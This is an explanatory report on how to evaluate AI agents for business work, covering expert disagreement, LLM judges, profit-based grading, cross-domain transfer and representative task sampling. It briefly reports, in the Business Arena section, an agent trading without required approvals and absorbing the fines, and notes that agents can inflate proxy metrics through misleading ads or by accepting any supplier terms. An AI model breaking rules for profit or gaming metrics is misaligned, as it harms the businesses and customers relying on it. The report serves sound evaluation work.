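All of these corrections assume that the experts' verdict is correct. That is reasonable in accounting, where all three experts agreed on 89.2 percent of criteria, but much more doubtful for a campaign idea.

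### What success means when experts disagree

In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat and colleagues had 678 professionals choose between two short texts by different models, such as campaign ideas for the same brand, without knowing which models had written them. The study collected 11,012 comparisons across 100 brands.

The researchers then gave each of the 16 models a strength θ, chosen to fit the comparison results as closely as possible. Under this method, called a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). The best model, DeepSeek Chat, had a strength of 0.18 and the worst had −0.27, so the best would beat the worst only about 61 percent of the time.

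This gap is surprisingly small, given that the models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out years before most of the others. The models may be about equally good at writing a 50-word idea, or individual professionals may have clear preferences that differ because they want different things. American participants favoured OpenAI's o3, for instance, while Australian and British ones tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. To tell these explanations apart, a study would need many experts to judge the same pair of ideas.

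LLM judges did not reproduce the professionals' ranking. Bhat and colleagues tested three models as judges, each with three sets of instructions, on three types of text. Each judge saw every pair of texts twice, in opposite orders, and a text won only if the judge chose it both times. A rank correlation of 1 means a judge ranked the models exactly as the professionals did, and 0 means no relationship. The 27 correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and only five were above 0.5. The judges often ranked o3 near the top, whereas the professionals ranked it near the middle.

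Some of this disagreement was probably unavoidable, because the 16 models were so close together that a second group of professionals might also have ranked them quite differently. The judge models dated from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

The advertising group WPP reports better results in *Creativity evaluation pod*, which describes a system that uses Gemini 3 to score campaign ideas on several scales. One is WPP's own framework, which runs from 0 to 12 and measures qualities such as how boldly an idea breaks with the conventions of its category. WPP compared the system's scores with those that creative professionals had given to past campaigns and found an error as low as 0.7 points. Repeated scores on WPP's framework typically differed by only about 0.2 points.

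This is evidence that an LLM judge can learn a particular company's standards, but not that it can recognise creativity in general. If most of the ideas had similar scores, a judge could get a small error by giving every idea the average score. A judge's scores can also be consistent but wrong. For three other scales, the example scores that guided the judge came from Gemini rather than people, and for two of those, the examples were Reddit stories, not marketing campaigns.

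WPP used the grading system to compare five idea generators, and its own product, which is built on Gemini 3, came first on three of the four main scales. Gemini 3 was also the judge, so it was grading a product based on itself. Simple favouritism can't fully explain the ranking, since Gemini 3 on its own came fourth of five on WPP's framework. An independent test would have professionals compare the same ideas without knowing which generator produced them.

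A general creativity rubric is no substitute either. Bhat and colleagues also gave the models standard creativity exercises, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, and had LLM judges score the answers. Nearly all the models got top marks for the number and variety of their ideas on the inner-tube exercise. Originality scores varied more, but they correlated at only 0.33 with the marketing professionals' preferences.

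When experts disagree, the tester has to decide how many of them must approve a result for it to count as a success. Suppose three marketing directors review each campaign plan, and each independently accepts 70 percent. The success rate is 34 percent if all three must accept a plan, 78 percent if two must, and 97 percent if one is enough. This rule alone can make a marketing agent look worse or far better than a legal agent.

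The right grading rule depends on how the company makes decisions. If one director approves all campaigns, that director's approval should decide the grade, even if other experts would disagree. If the company wants to know whether the agent could replace an outside agency, it can have several experts compare the agent's plans with the agency's without knowing which is which. A win rate of 50 percent would then mean that the experts have no overall preference, although each may have a strong one.

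When brainstorming, a team may need only one good idea out of ten, so an agent's best idea matters more than its average one, and ten versions of the same idea are of little use. Bhat and colleagues measured how varied each model's ideas were by generating ten responses to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most varied ideas, although Gemini ranked near the bottom for the quality of single campaign ideas. Grading one idea at a time could therefore rule out a model that would be useful for brainstorming.

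### Grading by business results

A company could avoid arguments about taste by measuring whether the agent makes money. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in a simulated marketplace. Each agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. It chooses products, sets prices, advertises, answers customers and applies for required permits. The products and supplier offers come from real listings on Alibaba.com, where the research team works.

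The researchers ran 15 models ten times each. Mean final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51 percent of all runs lost money. Only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run. The best human-designed strategy, which used only information available to the agents, earned $436,195.

Even when success is measured in money, the success rate depends on the threshold. About half of the runs avoided losing money, which an agent can't do by staying idle because the shop has to pay fixed costs every day. But even the best model was, on average, less than halfway to matching the experts' strategy.

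Profit combines everything the agent did into one number, which can hide serious weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the most but turned only 57 percent of customer inquiries into sales, while Claude Opus 4.8 managed 84 percent and earned much less. The researchers' experiments suggest this is because product choice affected earnings more than customer replies did. Choosing products based on evidence of demand added $63,600 to final net worth compared with buying only the cheapest, while careful replies added only about $5,600 compared with generic ones. How much each skill matters therefore depends on how the designers built the market.

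Grading by profit also treats breaking the law as a cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro paid an average of about $2,900 in fines for trading without the required approvals and still came first. Under a rule that gave zero for any illegal sale, GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, which paid no fines, might have beaten it. A company that would never accept illegal trading shouldn't choose an agent by profit alone.

Luck affects outcomes more than it affects scores on most graded tasks. Pan and colleagues report a reliability of 0.944 for the average of ten runs, where 1 would mean that chance had no effect on the differences between models. This implies a reliability of only about 0.63 for a single run, so more than a third of the variation between single results would be due to chance. All ten runs also used the same market conditions, and repeating them would not test how the models perform in other markets. For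 example, a model that did well by charging high prices might do worse against tougher competitors.

A real company gets only one run, and its market changes while the agent is working. If dishwasher sales rise after a campaign, the cause may be the agent's plan, a competitor's price increase or more people moving house. The company can separate the campaign's effect from the other causes by showing two campaigns to randomly chosen groups of customers at the same time. But if one campaign persuades 2.0 percent of people to buy and the other 2.2 percent, the company would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

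It is hard to tell which decision caused a result when the result appears much later. An agent in *Business Arena* may buy too much stock in the first week and run out of cash in the third. Pan and colleagues can trace each gain or loss through the simulation's records. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash made a 31.5 percent margin on a product it priced well, but lost 37 percent on another because it underestimated the delivery costs. The researchers can also save the simulation at any point and replay it with a different decision.

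The delay varies between domains. A company can count the sales from an online advertisement within days, but a badly negotiated liability cap costs nothing until something goes wrong, perhaps years later. Outcome measures are therefore much more practical for some marketing work than for most contract work. Some substitutes are faster to measure, but an agent can raise them without improving the outcome. It can increase clicks with misleading advertisements that produce no sales, or increase the number of contracts signed per month by accepting whatever the supplier proposes.

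## Whether success in one domain predicts success in another

A company that wants an agent to review contracts may find no public test that resembles its own work, but many scores for software, mathematics and accounting. How useful those scores are depends on what the company wants to predict: which of several models will be best at contracts, how often that model will succeed, or whether learning one kind of work will make an agent better at another.

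### Three meanings of transfer

People call all of these predictions "transfer," but a good result for one is weak evidence for the others. Suppose four models have the following success rates, in percent.

| Model | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 20 |
| D | 50 | 10 |

The models rank in the same order in both domains, so the rank correlation is 1, but every model's success rate is 40 percentage points lower in the second domain. A company that picked model A for its score in the first domain would also get the best model for the second, but it would be badly wrong to expect an 80 percent success rate there.

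A model's score in one domain can also be a good estimate of its score in another even when the models rank differently in the two. If four models scored 61, 60, 59 and 58 percent in one domain and 58, 59, 60 and 61 percent in the other, their order would be reversed (a rank correlation of −1), but each model's two scores would differ by at most three points.

Testing whether training in one domain helps in another requires comparing the same model before and after training. If training on the first domain raised model D's success rate there from 50 to 65 percent, its 10 percent rate in the second domain could rise, stay the same or fall, and the table doesn't show which would happen.

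### How far rankings carry over

AI models rank fairly similarly across general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 75 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.68 and about 80 percent of the time at 0.79, compared with 50 percent by chance.

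This agreement suggests that models differ mainly in one general ability. Researchers test this idea with factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in scores a single hidden quantity could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.

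Earlier results were less clear-cut. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis in which one factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance, and an older analysis that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The percentages depend on the models, benchmarks and statistical method, so comparing them doesn't show that the general factor is growing.

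Even when one factor explains 75 percent of the variance in scores, models with the same general ability can score very differently. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 16 points, the unexplained quarter of the variance has a standard deviation of 8 points, so two such models could easily score ten points apart. Some of the unexplained variance follows a pattern, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names after Anthropic's Claude models. The name suggests that models from one developer can share strengths and weaknesses.

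The correlations also flatter the benchmarks when the data cover many years. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so including both makes any two rankings look alike, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out. A company usually chooses among current models, which differ much less. A standard formula estimates what happens to a correlation r when the candidates vary less than the full group:

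r among the candidates = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the candidates' spread divided by the spread of the full group. If r is 0.73, the correlation falls to 0.47 when the candidates vary half as much as the full group, and to 0.34 when they vary a third as much.

The same effect appears in business domains. The January scores on APEX-Agents give these rank correlations:

| Professions | All eight models | Six strongest models |
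|---|---|---|
| Banking and consulting | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Consulting and law | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Banking and law | 0.48 | −0.20 |

Much of the agreement between professions comes from two weak models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking, which took the bottom two places in every profession. Among the other six, GPT-5 tied for first in banking and came last in law. These correlations are very uncertain because there are so few models and often only a few points separate them. The −0.20 correlation between banking and law gives a company no reason to pick a legal agent by its banking score, though it doesn't show that models good at banking are bad at law. OmegaUse-OfficeVal supports the same conclusion, since the best model there varied by domain.

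Rankings seem to agree more when the work is similar. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests how well models understand images that an agent would have to act on. Its ranking correlated at 0.67 with a benchmark of image reasoning, 0.59 with one of science questions and 0.44 with one of chart reading. Its spatial planning section correlated at 0.895 with a benchmark in which models act in a simulated physical world. The first three comparisons used only 150 to 250 questions each, so chance probably lowered those correlations somewhat.

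### Predicting ability from transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a model's attempt at a task, including its reasoning and tool use. It may contain information about ability that the score leaves out, particularly on easy tasks that every leading model gets right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether such transcripts can predict success on harder tasks.

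The researchers showed an LLM judge two correct solutions to the same task and asked which came from the more capable model, repeating this for many tasks and pairs of models. They used the verdicts to estimate each newer model's ability, with older models of known ability as reference points. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing that every new model was as good as the average older one.

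They then used transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. Lower numbers are better.

| Source of transcripts | Ability predicted | Squared error | Error with the domain's own transcripts | Error of the simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Coding | 0.35 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Science | Coding | 1.59 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 2.52 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Coding | Cybersecurity | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
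| Science | Cybersecurity | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | Cybersecurity | 1.16 | 0.26 | 1.39 |

Mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability with 18 times the error of coding transcripts, and science transcripts with 11 times the error. Neither did significantly better than the simple guess, and mathematics did slightly worse. However, coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did.

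A plausible reason is that the coding and cybersecurity tasks required agents to use tools over many steps, while the mathematics and science tasks involved no tools. A record of agentic work shows how well a model reasons and how it explores files and reacts to errors. But the researchers can't rule out that the subject matters more than the use of tools, because they didn't compare both kinds of task within one domain.

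None of the four is a business domain, and the study's predictions were based on transcripts rather than scores. Nobody appears to have tested whether the pattern holds for business work. If it did, a company choosing an agent for contract review would learn more from watching it reconcile accounts than from watching it answer law exam questions.

### Why levels of success rarely carry over

Even if a single general ability explained every difference between models, success rates would still vary by domain, because some tasks are harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. For its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a separate S-shaped curve to each benchmark. A curve of this kind has the form:

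expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a is 1, a set of advertising tasks has a difficulty of 1, and a set of contract reviews has a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 2 would score 73 percent on the advertising tasks and 27 percent on the contract reviews. A model with an ability of 3 would score 88 percent and 50 percent. The better model scores higher in both domains, but the gap between the domains shrinks from 46 to 38 points, so the gap measured for one model doesn't exactly predict the gap for another.

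In *NatureBench* (2026), coding agents try to match the best results published in *Nature* and its sister journals. The combined success rate for ten agents ranged from 60.0 percent in relational reasoning to 17.9 percent in biomedical modelling. The domains ranked in roughly the same order of difficulty for all ten agents, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 1.00 between each agent's order and the combined one. The two leading models in *Agents' Last Exam* were also strong and weak in similar domains. Much of the gap between domains therefore comes from the tasks and their grading.

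Faults in a benchmark also distort scores more than rankings. A lenient grader raises every agent's score but mostly leaves their order the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites a review that found serious faults in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, such as tasks that an agent can pass without the relevant skill. In the paper's own experiments on eight benchmarks, results from some of the tasks predicted the full rankings better than the full scores. These predictions were made within benchmarks, so they don't show that rankings carry over between domains.

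A change of harness can reverse the gap between two domains. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax-M3 in two harnesses. In Claude Code, it scored 49.4 percent on SealQA, a test of answering questions with web search, and 9.1 percent on the business workflows of AutomationBench. In Codex, it scored 21.5 percent on SealQA and 34.4 percent on AutomationBench. A company that saw only the Claude Code scores would have concluded that the model was much worse at business workflows than at search.

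### Training on office work, testing on software

The clearest evidence that learning can cross domains comes from Surge AI. In August 2026, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, reported on training an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then practised the tasks by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of grading criteria it met. These are its success rates on a single attempt, in percent:

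| Test | Type of work | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | Same as the training | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across several tools | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |

The office tasks contained no code from the software projects, so the model must have learned something more general. Ritchie and colleagues compared its work before and after training and found that it had become better at choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of relevant information, sticking to the original requirements, and checking the result.

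For example, one office task required the model to reconcile a library's history books across several files. The original model extracted 44 books from part of a spreadsheet and never checked whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. In a software task that required changing how a component worked, the original model left code elsewhere that still relied on the old version. The trained model searched for that code and updated it.

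Statistics from the 731 software tasks also fit this account. The model ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of attempts, up from 37.5 percent. It also reread less material and added about a quarter as many lines of code.

The training improved the model at software work, but it isn't clear which part of the training helped. Imitating Kimi K2.6 may have taught the model better habits that had little to do with office work. Ritchie and colleagues did not train another copy on an equal amount of software work for comparison. They used one model and one training run, and they chose the examples for clarity. The office score comes from only 40 tasks. Surge AI also benefits commercially from evidence that its training data has wide effects.

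The study also does not show how much a model's training on software helps it with contracts or campaign plans. This direction of transfer matters most to business users because developers already train models heavily on software.

### Learning from notes

An agent can also learn without changes to the model, by writing notes about past tasks and reading them before new ones. Companies can set this up themselves, and notes from one department may end up in another.

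*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an agent's notes from earlier tasks help with new ones. Each group of tasks takes place in a simulated business with its own hidden rules, such as which sales leads have priority or when an invoice expires. The agent studies five training tasks and writes down what it has learned. A new copy of the agent then reads the notes and attempts five different tasks in the same business, which combine the rules in new ways.

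The agent received feedback in several ways. In one method, few-shot, it sees the correct answers to the training tasks. In another, reflect, it attempts the tasks, sees only its scores and revises its notes over three rounds. Within the same business, few-shot raised Claude Opus 4.8's average accuracy by 16.4 points, compared with 8.6 points for reflect.

To test transfer, the researchers picked one group from each of three domains: answering customers' quote requests (customer relationship management, or CRM), purchasing (enterprise resource planning, or ERP) and investment (finance). They gave the notes from each group to agents working in the other two, for a total of six transfers.

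Few-shot notes lowered scores in five of the six transfers. The largest drop was 5.0 points, when an agent used finance notes for ERP tasks. Reflect notes raised scores in half of the transfers, by up to 6.5 points (from ERP to finance), and never lowered them by more than 1.0 point. Notes from CRM raised finance scores by 5.9 points but CRM scores by only 2.6.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees the answers learns too much about those particular tasks, while one that sees only its scores learns more general lessons. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each result comes from five test tasks with three attempts each, so a 25-point drop on one task would cause the 5-point loss. If notes had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least five of the six changes would still be negative about 11 percent of the time.

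An agent's notes from earlier tasks can lower its scores on new ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview learned from five court administration tasks in which certain fees never appeared, and it wrote a rule in its notes never to charge them. The rule fitted those tasks but not courts with different fee schedules. With its few-shot notes, the agent scored 73.9 percent when it repeated the training tasks but only 39.8 percent on new ones, compared with 48.4 percent without notes. All of these tasks were in the same domain, so the problem was that the rule lacked a condition, not that the subject had changed.

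*AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a different system, which compares an agent's failures with its successes and writes simple rules, longer procedures or instructions for a separate helper agent. The system keeps a new item only if it fixes some earlier failures without spoiling any of the successes used to check it.

The researchers tested transfer on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in five domains. The table shows the gain in percentage points when agents in the column's domain used material learned in the row's domain. The last row gives the success rate without this material.

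| Learned in | Finance | Operations | Healthcare | Governance | Data and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 15.8 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Operations | 6.3 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Healthcare | 7.9 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Governance | 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| Data and documents | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Success rate without it | 52.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 80.4 | 78.4 |

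The average gain was 14.2 points within the same domain and 7.0 points across domains, so about half of the benefit carried over. All 25 combinations improved. However, Qiu and colleagues have no records of how many tasks each number is based on, or of any repeated runs. If SkillFlow's tasks are spread evenly, each domain has about 33, and one task is worth 3 points. A gain of 1.4 points could then easily be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single number in the table.

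The two studies found opposite effects for similar pairs of domains. In GDPevo, finance notes lowered agents' scores in purchasing by 5.0 points, while in SkillFlow, material learned in finance raised their scores in operations and supply chain work by 8.1 points. The design of the tasks might explain the difference. GDPevo builds its tasks around rules that hold in only one business, so an agent has little to gain from another business's rules. SkillFlow keeps the same sequence of steps and changes the details, so a procedure learned with financial records can still work with medical ones. AutoRefine's checks may also have removed some harmful notes.

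### Shared structure and local knowledge

Two tasks have shared structure when they require similar ways of working. Reviewing a contract and reconciling accounts both require an agent to find the files, work out which version is current, remember the request and check the finished work against it. Local knowledge applies to one profession, company or piece of software. For example, a rule that a supplier may not cap its liability below one year's fees is of no use in bookkeeping.

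Zhao and colleagues' system sorts what an agent has learned into four parts, which they tested separately. They took each part from either spreadsheet tasks or AutomationBench and gave it to the model GLM-5.2 on five other benchmarks, for ten transfers per part. The averages in the table are calculated from their individual results.

| Part | Content | Transfers that helped | Average change in points |
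|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Planning, monitoring and checking the work | 9 of 10 | +3.6 |
| Experience | What to do in particular situations | 3 of 10 | 0.0 |
| Tool | How to use particular software | 1 of 10 | −0.5 |
| Script | Ready-made programs | 1 of 10 | −0.7 |

Only the advice on planning and checking regularly helped in other domains. Its largest gain, 7.1 points, came from applying advice from spreadsheets to business workflows. The only transfer with no gain was from spreadsheets to mathematics problems, where the agent never opened the advice.

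Agents opened the tool notes and scripts in at most 3 percent of attempts, so the results don't show that this material would fail if agents used it. They may have judged it irrelevant, often correctly. The material did help on the spreadsheet tasks it came from, where removing the scripts lowered GLM-5.2's score by 8.0 points, more than removing any other part did.

This fits the results from office training, where the improvements that carried over to software were also in tracking information and verifying results. It also suggests that transfer should be stronger where agents fail through careless work than where they fail because they don't know a rule. In the accounting task, the agent never opened the addendum that explained the legal fees. Better habits could have prevented that, but the agent would still have needed enough accounting knowledge to correct the books.

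### What a buyer can infer from a score in another domain

A buyer choosing a model for contract review can use scores from other domains to draw up a shortlist, because a model that is far behind in several kinds of agentic work is unlikely to be the best at it. Among the leading models, a lead of a few points in another domain is very weak evidence of which is better, so the buyer has to compare them on contracts. Scores from long tasks with files and tools probably deserve more weight than scores from exam questions, although the evidence for this comes from coding and cybersecurity.

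A buyer can roughly estimate how often an agent will succeed at contract work from its score in another domain, but only if other agents have attempted both kinds of work under the same conditions. Suppose earlier agents averaged 60 percent on a benchmark's accounting tasks and 30 percent on its legal tasks. Their odds of success (successes per failure) were 1.5 in accounting and 0.43 in law, or 3.5 times as high in accounting. If a new agent scores 90 percent in accounting, its odds there are 9. Dividing by 3.5 gives odds of 2.57 in law, or an estimated success rate of 72 percent.

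Subtracting the 30-point gap would have given 60 percent. The calculation with odds assumes that improvements in ability raise the odds of success equally on both sets of tasks. It predicts success on the benchmark's legal tasks, which may be easier or harder than the buyer's own contracts.

A vendor's claim that its agent has improved by working for other customers needs to be tested in the buyer's own domain. In contract review, for example, the buyer can run the same reviews with and without the agent's notes from that earlier work. General advice, such as checking that no amendment is missing, is worth trying. A rule from another company should come with the conditions under which it applies, because an agent may follow it confidently where it is wrong.

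## Choosing tasks and environments that represent the intended work

A company that wants to know how well an agent will handle its contracts can test the agent on a sample of them. The test is representative if it has roughly the same mix of tasks as the agent's future work and if its conditions resemble the office in the respects that affect success. The company therefore has to decide what work the agent will get before picking test tasks.

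Suppose the software company with the 12-rule policy reviewed 600 supplier contracts last year: 300 renewals, 180 new agreements on its own template and 120 new agreements on the supplier's template. If the agent will review all such contracts, those 600 are a good approximation of the population, the full set of tasks it will face. If the lawyers plan to keep the largest deals for themselves, those deals don't belong in the population and would probably make the test harder than the job. The company can then draw test contracts at random. This is slower than asking the lawyers for examples, but the lawyers would probably favor contracts they remember because they caused trouble.

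The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed this idea in the 1940s and 1950s and called it representative design. He argued that psychologists sampled people carefully but tested them in a few artificial situations, then drew conclusions about everyday life. For a study he published in 1944, he sampled situations from one student's life. An experimenter stopped her at intervals during her normal day and asked how large the object in front of her was.

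Agent benchmarks can also draw many tasks from a few situations. The 160 banking tasks in APEX-Agents come from ten simulated projects, so an oddity in one project's files could affect about 16 tasks.

### Starting from a list of occupations

GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* both start from official US data on occupations. GDPval's 44 occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues included an occupation only if at least 60 percent of its work was digital, with important and frequent tasks counting more toward that share. Experienced professionals then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and other experts rated how representative the tasks were.

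This gives broad coverage, but the proportions are arbitrary because each occupation gets a similar number of tasks regardless of how many people work in it. The researchers also left out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's proprietary software or communication between people. For example, a contract review that requires a call to the sales team would not qualify.

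For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues grouped occupations that use similar software into 55 fields. By their count, 16 earlier benchmarks combined miss 13 of these fields, and GDPval covers only 16 of the 55. The comparison favours their own benchmark because they drew up the list of fields, and it shows only whether a benchmark includes a field at all.

Their admission rules also exclude small jobs. They would reject "Apply a color filter in DaVinci", a single edit in a video program, but accept moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which combines several kinds of editing. This makes sense for a test of long projects, but an employee might ask for dozens of small edits for every project that large, so the pass rate could be far below the share of everyday requests that an agent handles correctly.

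### Buying finished projects

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected work that freelancers had already done. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork and kept the 43 that suited a standardised test. They hired 358 freelancers, who supplied 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review and some additions from other sources, the benchmark had 240 projects in 23 categories.

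The excluded categories include local photography, which requires someone to be on site, and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily judge in a web viewer. The researchers also excluded search engine optimisation, a marketing service that helps a website rank higher in search results, because evaluators would have to wait to see whether it worked. They also removed projects that required interaction with people, and some whose files their viewer couldn't display.

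Mazeika and colleagues say the remaining projects are still highly representative of remote work. As evidence, they report that the average project took about as long as the average job in a random sample from Upwork. But the projects could match the market in average length and still include too many animations. Freelancers could only provide work they had permission to share, so confidential business documents are probably rare.

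### Writing tasks and making them harder

Before building APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 finance professionals, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. The benchmark can therefore be compared with the work it is meant to represent.

The legal tasks match lawyers' work fairly well. Research took up 25 percent of lawyers' core working time and makes up 29 percent of the legal tasks. Contracts and other legal documents took up 15 percent of their time, and contract reviews make up 19 percent of the tasks. The banking tasks match bankers' work less well. Bankers spent about 14 percent of their core time on research and 12 percent on presentations, but only three of the 160 banking tasks are market or sector research, and the other 157 involve financial models or valuation. Only six of the benchmark's 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a presentation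 file.

The professionals spent 47 percent of their time on "core" work and another 38 percent on administration, messages and meetings. A bank that wants an agent only for financial models can ignore the non-core work, but a high score on modeling tasks wouldn't show that the agent could do a banker's whole job.

The professionals also revised draft tasks after trying them on leading models, and Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how much this made the benchmark unrepresentative. The effect could be large. Suppose a banker writes ten ordinary tasks and a model passes six. If the banker then rewrites those six until the model fails, the model's success rate on the benchmark is zero, even though it could do most of the original work and the mix of task types may be the same.

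### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

Usage logs show what people actually ask agents to do. Alibaba.com, a wholesale marketplace, offers merchants an agent called Accio, and the team behind it used its records to build a benchmark called RealReplicaBench. The Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, describes how the team chose the tasks:

| Stage | Number |
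|---|---|
| Complete conversations | 1.6 million |
| Workflows extracted from them | 200,000 |
| Workflows of high commercial value | About 2,000 |
| Tasks that the team could reproduce and check | 107 |

One task is to put a custom yoga mat up for sale, using three suppliers' quotes and a pile of unlabelled photos. Another is to find the cheapest way to ship electronics from Dongguan to Dallas within 30 days. Others involve settling disputes over returns or combining orders from three marketplaces into one set of accounts.

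The 107 tasks are clearly things merchants need, but they don't show how often merchants need them. The third stage favours valuable work over common work. The last stage cuts the list by about 95 percent, although some of the reduction may come from merging similar workflows. A merchant who mostly wants help with product descriptions could find the agent much more or less reliable than its overall success rate suggests.

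The mix of tasks also affects which model is best. In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, Zhang (2026), the president of Alibaba.com, reports that no model led in every category of the benchmark, which is now called CommerceAgentBench. The model that was best at market research and requests for quotes fell behind on claims and on making listings comply with regulations, and a third model was best at publishing products and handling returns.

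To turn a log into a test, evaluators have to reconstruct the information the agent had at the time. *DuMateBench* (2026) uses anonymised sessions from an agent platform with millions of users. The researchers restore the order of events, choose a cutoff point, and give the tested agent only the messages and files that existed before that point. Without the cutoff, the agent might find the original solution among the files. A company that tests agents on last year's contracts needs a cutoff too, because the lawyer's finished review may be stored with the contract.

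Logs of requests to an agent are biased toward tasks that people think it can do. If the agent got a merchant's customs forms wrong twice, the merchant may have stopped asking, and customs forms will be rare in the log even though they are a large part of the job. A company that has never used an agent can instead use requests that employees sent to each other, such as emails to the legal department. These requests don't have this bias.

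### What checkable answers leave out

The final selection in RealReplicaBench included only tasks whose results a program could check. Many benchmarks have a similar rule, which excludes most open-ended work.

The clearest example is in *Agents' Last Exam*, where Sun and colleagues would reject the task of designing a new game but accept the task of reproducing an existing one. The two tasks might take equally long, but the second requires no decisions about what would make a good game. A designer could make the dishwasher campaign plan checkable in the same way, by specifying the audience, channels and prices and asking how many people the $200,000 would reach. An agent could answer that correctly and still be very bad at choosing an audience.

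In the same benchmark, a proposed task also goes back for redesign if it can only be scored by asking a model whether the result looks correct. A few tasks with visual results do use an LLM judge, but it answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall opinion.

*LiveAgentBench* (2026) takes its tasks from requests users posted online and grades answers by comparing text with an answer key. It keeps only requests whose answers don't change over time, which rules out questions like what a competitor charges today. Such prices may be easy to check on the day, but the answer key would soon be out of date.

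Tests can include open-ended work if people grade it. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore rely on evaluators' overall judgment, as GDPval does.

Another option is to leave the requests as they are and have judges score the results. *K-Bench* (2026) does this with real requests to a scientific agent. It contrasts its approach with RealClawBench, which rebuilt 281 sessions between software developers and agents but could keep a session only if a program could be written to check the result. K-Bench preserves the mix of requests, but its scores depend entirely on the quality of the judges.

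Filtering for checkable tasks probably makes a benchmark easier than the real work, because checkable tasks tend to be better specified. Revising tasks until models fail makes it harder. A benchmark that does both, as APEX-Agents does, could be easier or harder than the real work, and readers can't tell which from its score.

### Adjusting the results to the company's mix

A company doesn't need a test with exactly the right mix if it knows the agent's success rate on each type of task and how common each type is. It can calculate:

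expected success = Σ (share of task type × success on that type)

Σ means the sum of the products for all types. The table applies this calculation to the 600 contracts, using invented review times and success rates.

| Type of contract | Number | Lawyer's hours each | Share of contracts | Share of hours | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 300 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| New, on the company's template | 180 | 2.5 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
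| New, on the supplier's template | 120 | 6.25 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

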